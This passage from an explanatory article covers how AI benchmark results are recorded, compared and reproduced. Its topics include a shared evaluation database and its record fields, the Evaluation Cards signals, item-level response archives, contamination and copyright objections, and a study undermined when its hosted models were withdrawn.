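4. Results: one entry for each metric, with the score, its possible range, its error and whether higher is better.
5. Items: an optional linked file with each prompt, response, reference answer and grade.

A record also names the evaluation harness and keeps the date of the test separate from the date on which someone created the record.

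Here is how the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores might look if a contributor copied them from public web pages. Some field names are simplified.

| Block | Field | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Type | Documentation | Documentation |
| | Evaluator | First party | Third party |
| | Harness | Unknown | Inspect |
| Model | Name | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
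| Configuration | Temperature | Unknown | Provider's default |
| | Prompt | Unknown | Asks for step-by-step reasoning, no solved examples |
| | Repeats | Unknown | 16 |
| Results | Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| | Standard error | Unknown | 0.03 |
| | Lower is better | No | No |
| Items | Linked file | None | Could be made from Epoch AI's logs |

The format can't explain the 10-point gap, but anyone who opens the two records can see which of Anthropic's settings are unknown.

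The "lower is better" field is useful because some metrics are harder to interpret than accuracy. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Its value also depends on how the error is averaged. Batzner and colleagues found a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama 2 7B with a program that averaged over tokens and 8.79 with one that averaged over words, although the model's predictions were the same.

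Contributors can leave the configuration block empty, so the database can include old results that would fail a stricter standard. By May 2026 it held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models. But many records lack the settings a reader would need. When Batzner and colleagues gave equal weight to each of 31 source formats, they found that the temperature and the output limit were each present in 23% of records, and the hosting platform in 27%. Without the equal weighting, the platform was missing or unknown for more than 98% of results.

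The database keeps conflicting results side by side, such as the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU. Contributors can't edit an accepted record. To correct a mistake, they add a new record. The old one stays, with a link to its replacement, so a researcher who cited the old score can still find it.

### Evaluation Cards and missing settings

The same coalition built a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces four signals that show what is known about a score. The definitions below come from the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*.

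| Signal | Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Flags a result if any relevant setup item is missing, out of eight | The eight items don't include the prompt or the judge model |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Average coverage of 28 fields | A completed field can still be wrong or vague |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Labels the source as the developer, an outsider or both together | Depends on the label in the record |
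| Comparability | Do several reports of a score agree? | Flags gaps above 5% of the metric's range | Ignores chance |

Because of the first weakness, Anthropic could disclose all the relevant setup items for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pass the reproducibility check without publishing its prompt, one of the two settings Epoch AI wanted to know. A reader might find the prompt from the harness's name and version, but only if the evaluator used the harness's standard version of the test.

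The comparability signal would flag the 10-point gap, but it would also flag many harmless ones. If a model's chance of success varied evenly from 0% to 100% across the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, two single runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 points over a fifth of the time. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, a 3-point gap would almost certainly be real but would not trigger the flag.

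Ghosh and colleagues applied the signals to about 102,000 results, which covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. At least one setting needed for a rerun was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and limits of the run were always missing. Both the developer and an outsider had results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

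These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave unpublished. Contributors fill the database largely by running programs that copy leaderboards, and these programs can miss settings published on other pages. According to Batzner and colleagues, the program that copies Artificial Analysis's leaderboard collects scores, prices and response times. The company lists its temperature settings in a separate methodology document. When a field in the database is blank, a reader may still find the setting at the original source.

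The website has since changed its reproducibility check, which in the paper always required a temperature and an output limit. The current version accepts other sampling settings in place of the temperature, and it requires neither item when the evaluator scored likelihoods instead of generated text. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* now reports that 78% of 134,652 results are missing a required item. Both the check and the set of results changed, so the fall from 96.5% doesn't show that reporting improved.

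Independent confirmation is also rare. In the June paper, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and 52% of those groups had a gap of more than 5%. Some of the gaps may reflect different versions of a test under one name. To separate these versions, the website gives each score a path with up to five levels. For instance, the path for GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" starts at the MATH family, then goes through Artificial Analysis' collection, the MATH-500 benchmark and its advanced problems to accuracy.

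When a model has several results on a benchmark, the website's summary view shows their median, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*. For example, reports of 65% and 55% would appear as 60%, a score that nobody measured. The researcher view lists each result separately with its source and settings.

### What individual responses add

Readers can often find out why two scores differ if they have the responses to each item. Even a complete list of settings only helps them guess. If Anthropic had published its responses to the GPQA Diamond questions, someone could compare them with Epoch AI's. Longer reasoning in Anthropic's responses would suggest a difference in the prompt or another setting. If both sets had the same answer letters but different grades, the difference would come from the scorer.

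Item-level data (the response and grade for each item) also allow several calculations that an average does not:

- A paired test can show whether a small gap between two models is real.
- If a reference answer turns out to be wrong, an evaluator can regrade the saved responses without running the models again.
- If two evaluators left out different items, a reader can compare their models on the items that both used. OpenAI ran 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Epoch AI ran 484, so they have at least 461 tasks in common.

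The first and third calculations need only a grade for each item, while regrading also needs the responses.

Batzner and colleagues showed how useful the responses can be. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared their grades with the official ones item by item. Most agreed closely. On one benchmark where they didn't, the official run and the rerun had used different items because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official responses from the Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, while the new responses had text and scored slightly higher. A reader with only the averages could have mistaken this second difference for random variation.

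Item-level data from many models can also reveal faults in a benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One analysis measures each item's discrimination, the correlation between the models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. In a sample of 567 MMLU questions and 66 models, one question had a discrimination of 0.84, so strong models were much more likely than weak ones to get it right. Two others had values near or below zero. A value that low may mean that the reference answer is wrong or that the question tests an unusual skill, so someone has to read the question before removing it.

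Researchers also used the archive to find a possible problem with a task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests. The task gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped items that the same models tended to get right, items with the same correct answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Some models may tend to answer with certain animals, in which case the average score partly measures that tendency instead of deduction.

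OpenEval covers between 11 and 252 models per dataset. An item's discrimination depends on which models were tested, so estimates from datasets with fewer models are less reliable.

Epoch AI publishes logs with item-level data for many of its own runs, including the number of tokens used. It says its published task code is the same as, or extremely close to, the code it ran, and it plans to link each run to the exact version of the code.

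### Objections to publishing everything

The most serious objection is that published test questions can end up in training data. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before they can open its logs, which blocks automated programs but doesn't stop a person from copying the questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests keeping some items hidden, giving access only to verified users, or releasing the data after a fixed delay. It also argues that publication can help reduce contamination because developers can remove known test items from their training data and outsiders can check whether they did. This works only if developers make the effort, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. A delayed release is safer for a benchmark that evaluators already plan to replace.

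Copyright can prevent logs from being published even if nobody is worried about leaks. It has stopped Epoch AI from publishing its logs of MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems.

An evaluator could still publish an item number and a grade for each private or copyrighted question. Readers could then run paired tests and recalculate scores with some questions excluded, though they could not regrade the responses or judge the quality of the questions. This would be especially useful for composite indexes that give much of their weight to private tests.

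Evaluators already have the responses when a run ends, so the extra work of sharing them is in converting, checking and uploading. Every Eval Ever's programs automatically convert logs from HELM, Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness. Agents' logs take more space and may need more checking for private information, but storing them would usually cost far less than a rerun.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the results in their database would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, depending on model prices and whether a judge model grades the responses. They consider the lower figure unrealistic. The estimate assumes 1,000 short questions per result and leaves out the extra cost of agents and repeated runs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one leaderboard entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about $7,300.

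### When the model is gone

A complete record doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the test. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently eight open models could identify the parts of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. When Sarkar checked on 17 August, the hosting company had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in the main ranking.

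These were open models, so another company could in principle host the same weights. But hosts can introduce their own faults, and Sarkar had no way to verify exactly which weights the original host had used. Closed models pose a bigger problem because only the developer can offer them. Sarkar cites a published study that nobody could repeat after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made it possible to check the analysis without the models. Some prompts had been run in more than one batch, and there were two reasonable rules for choosing which batch to use. Switching rules changed the results of four of the eight models and lowered the share of perfectly consistent cases from 28% to 20.5%. Sarkar had used both rules at different times without recording which in the original notes, so discovering the problem required the saved outputs.

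Saved outputs did not help explain calls that returned nothing. An earlier version of the study called a DeepSeek model inaccessible after all 27 logged attempts failed. Sarkar later noticed that the testing software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged slow responses as connection failures. The model might have worked with a longer limit, but the host had already withdrawn it, so Sarkar retracted the claim. A useful log therefore includes the time limit and the reason for each failure as well as the successful responses.

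### Where to look

The table below covers the ten steps behind a score. Most of the information is in the evaluator's methodology page or code, or in the developer's report on the model. The last column is for readers who have looked there and found nothing.

| Step | Where to look | What a reader can still say without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item selection | Number of items, list of exclusions | If only the number is known, the missing share of items gives the widest possible range for the full score |
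| Prompt template | Task code, harness name and version | Models in the same table may be comparable if the evaluator used one setup for all; small gaps between tables mean little |
| Model settings and scaffold | Leaderboard columns, footnotes in the developer's report | The score belongs to the model and an unknown setup together |
| Response | Host, date of the run, logs | An unexpectedly low score for an open model may come from its host |
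| Answer extraction | Scorer code, sample responses | A score well below chance suggests unreadable answers; a normal score doesn't rule them out |
| Grade | Test suite, or the judge's name and prompt | Comparisons are safer within one table than between tables that may use different judges |
| Treatment of failures | Error policy, number of failed calls | If the number is known, counting every failure as wrong and then as correct gives the lowest and highest possible scores |
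| Average | Number of repeats, metric name, weights | The score might be for one attempt or the best of several; component scores allow a new total with known weights |
| Error bar | Caption, statistical notes | For right-or-wrong grades on n unrelated items, √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a rough standard error |
| Version | Change log, snapshot date, archived page | The publication date rules out later versions, but a change over time may come from the test |
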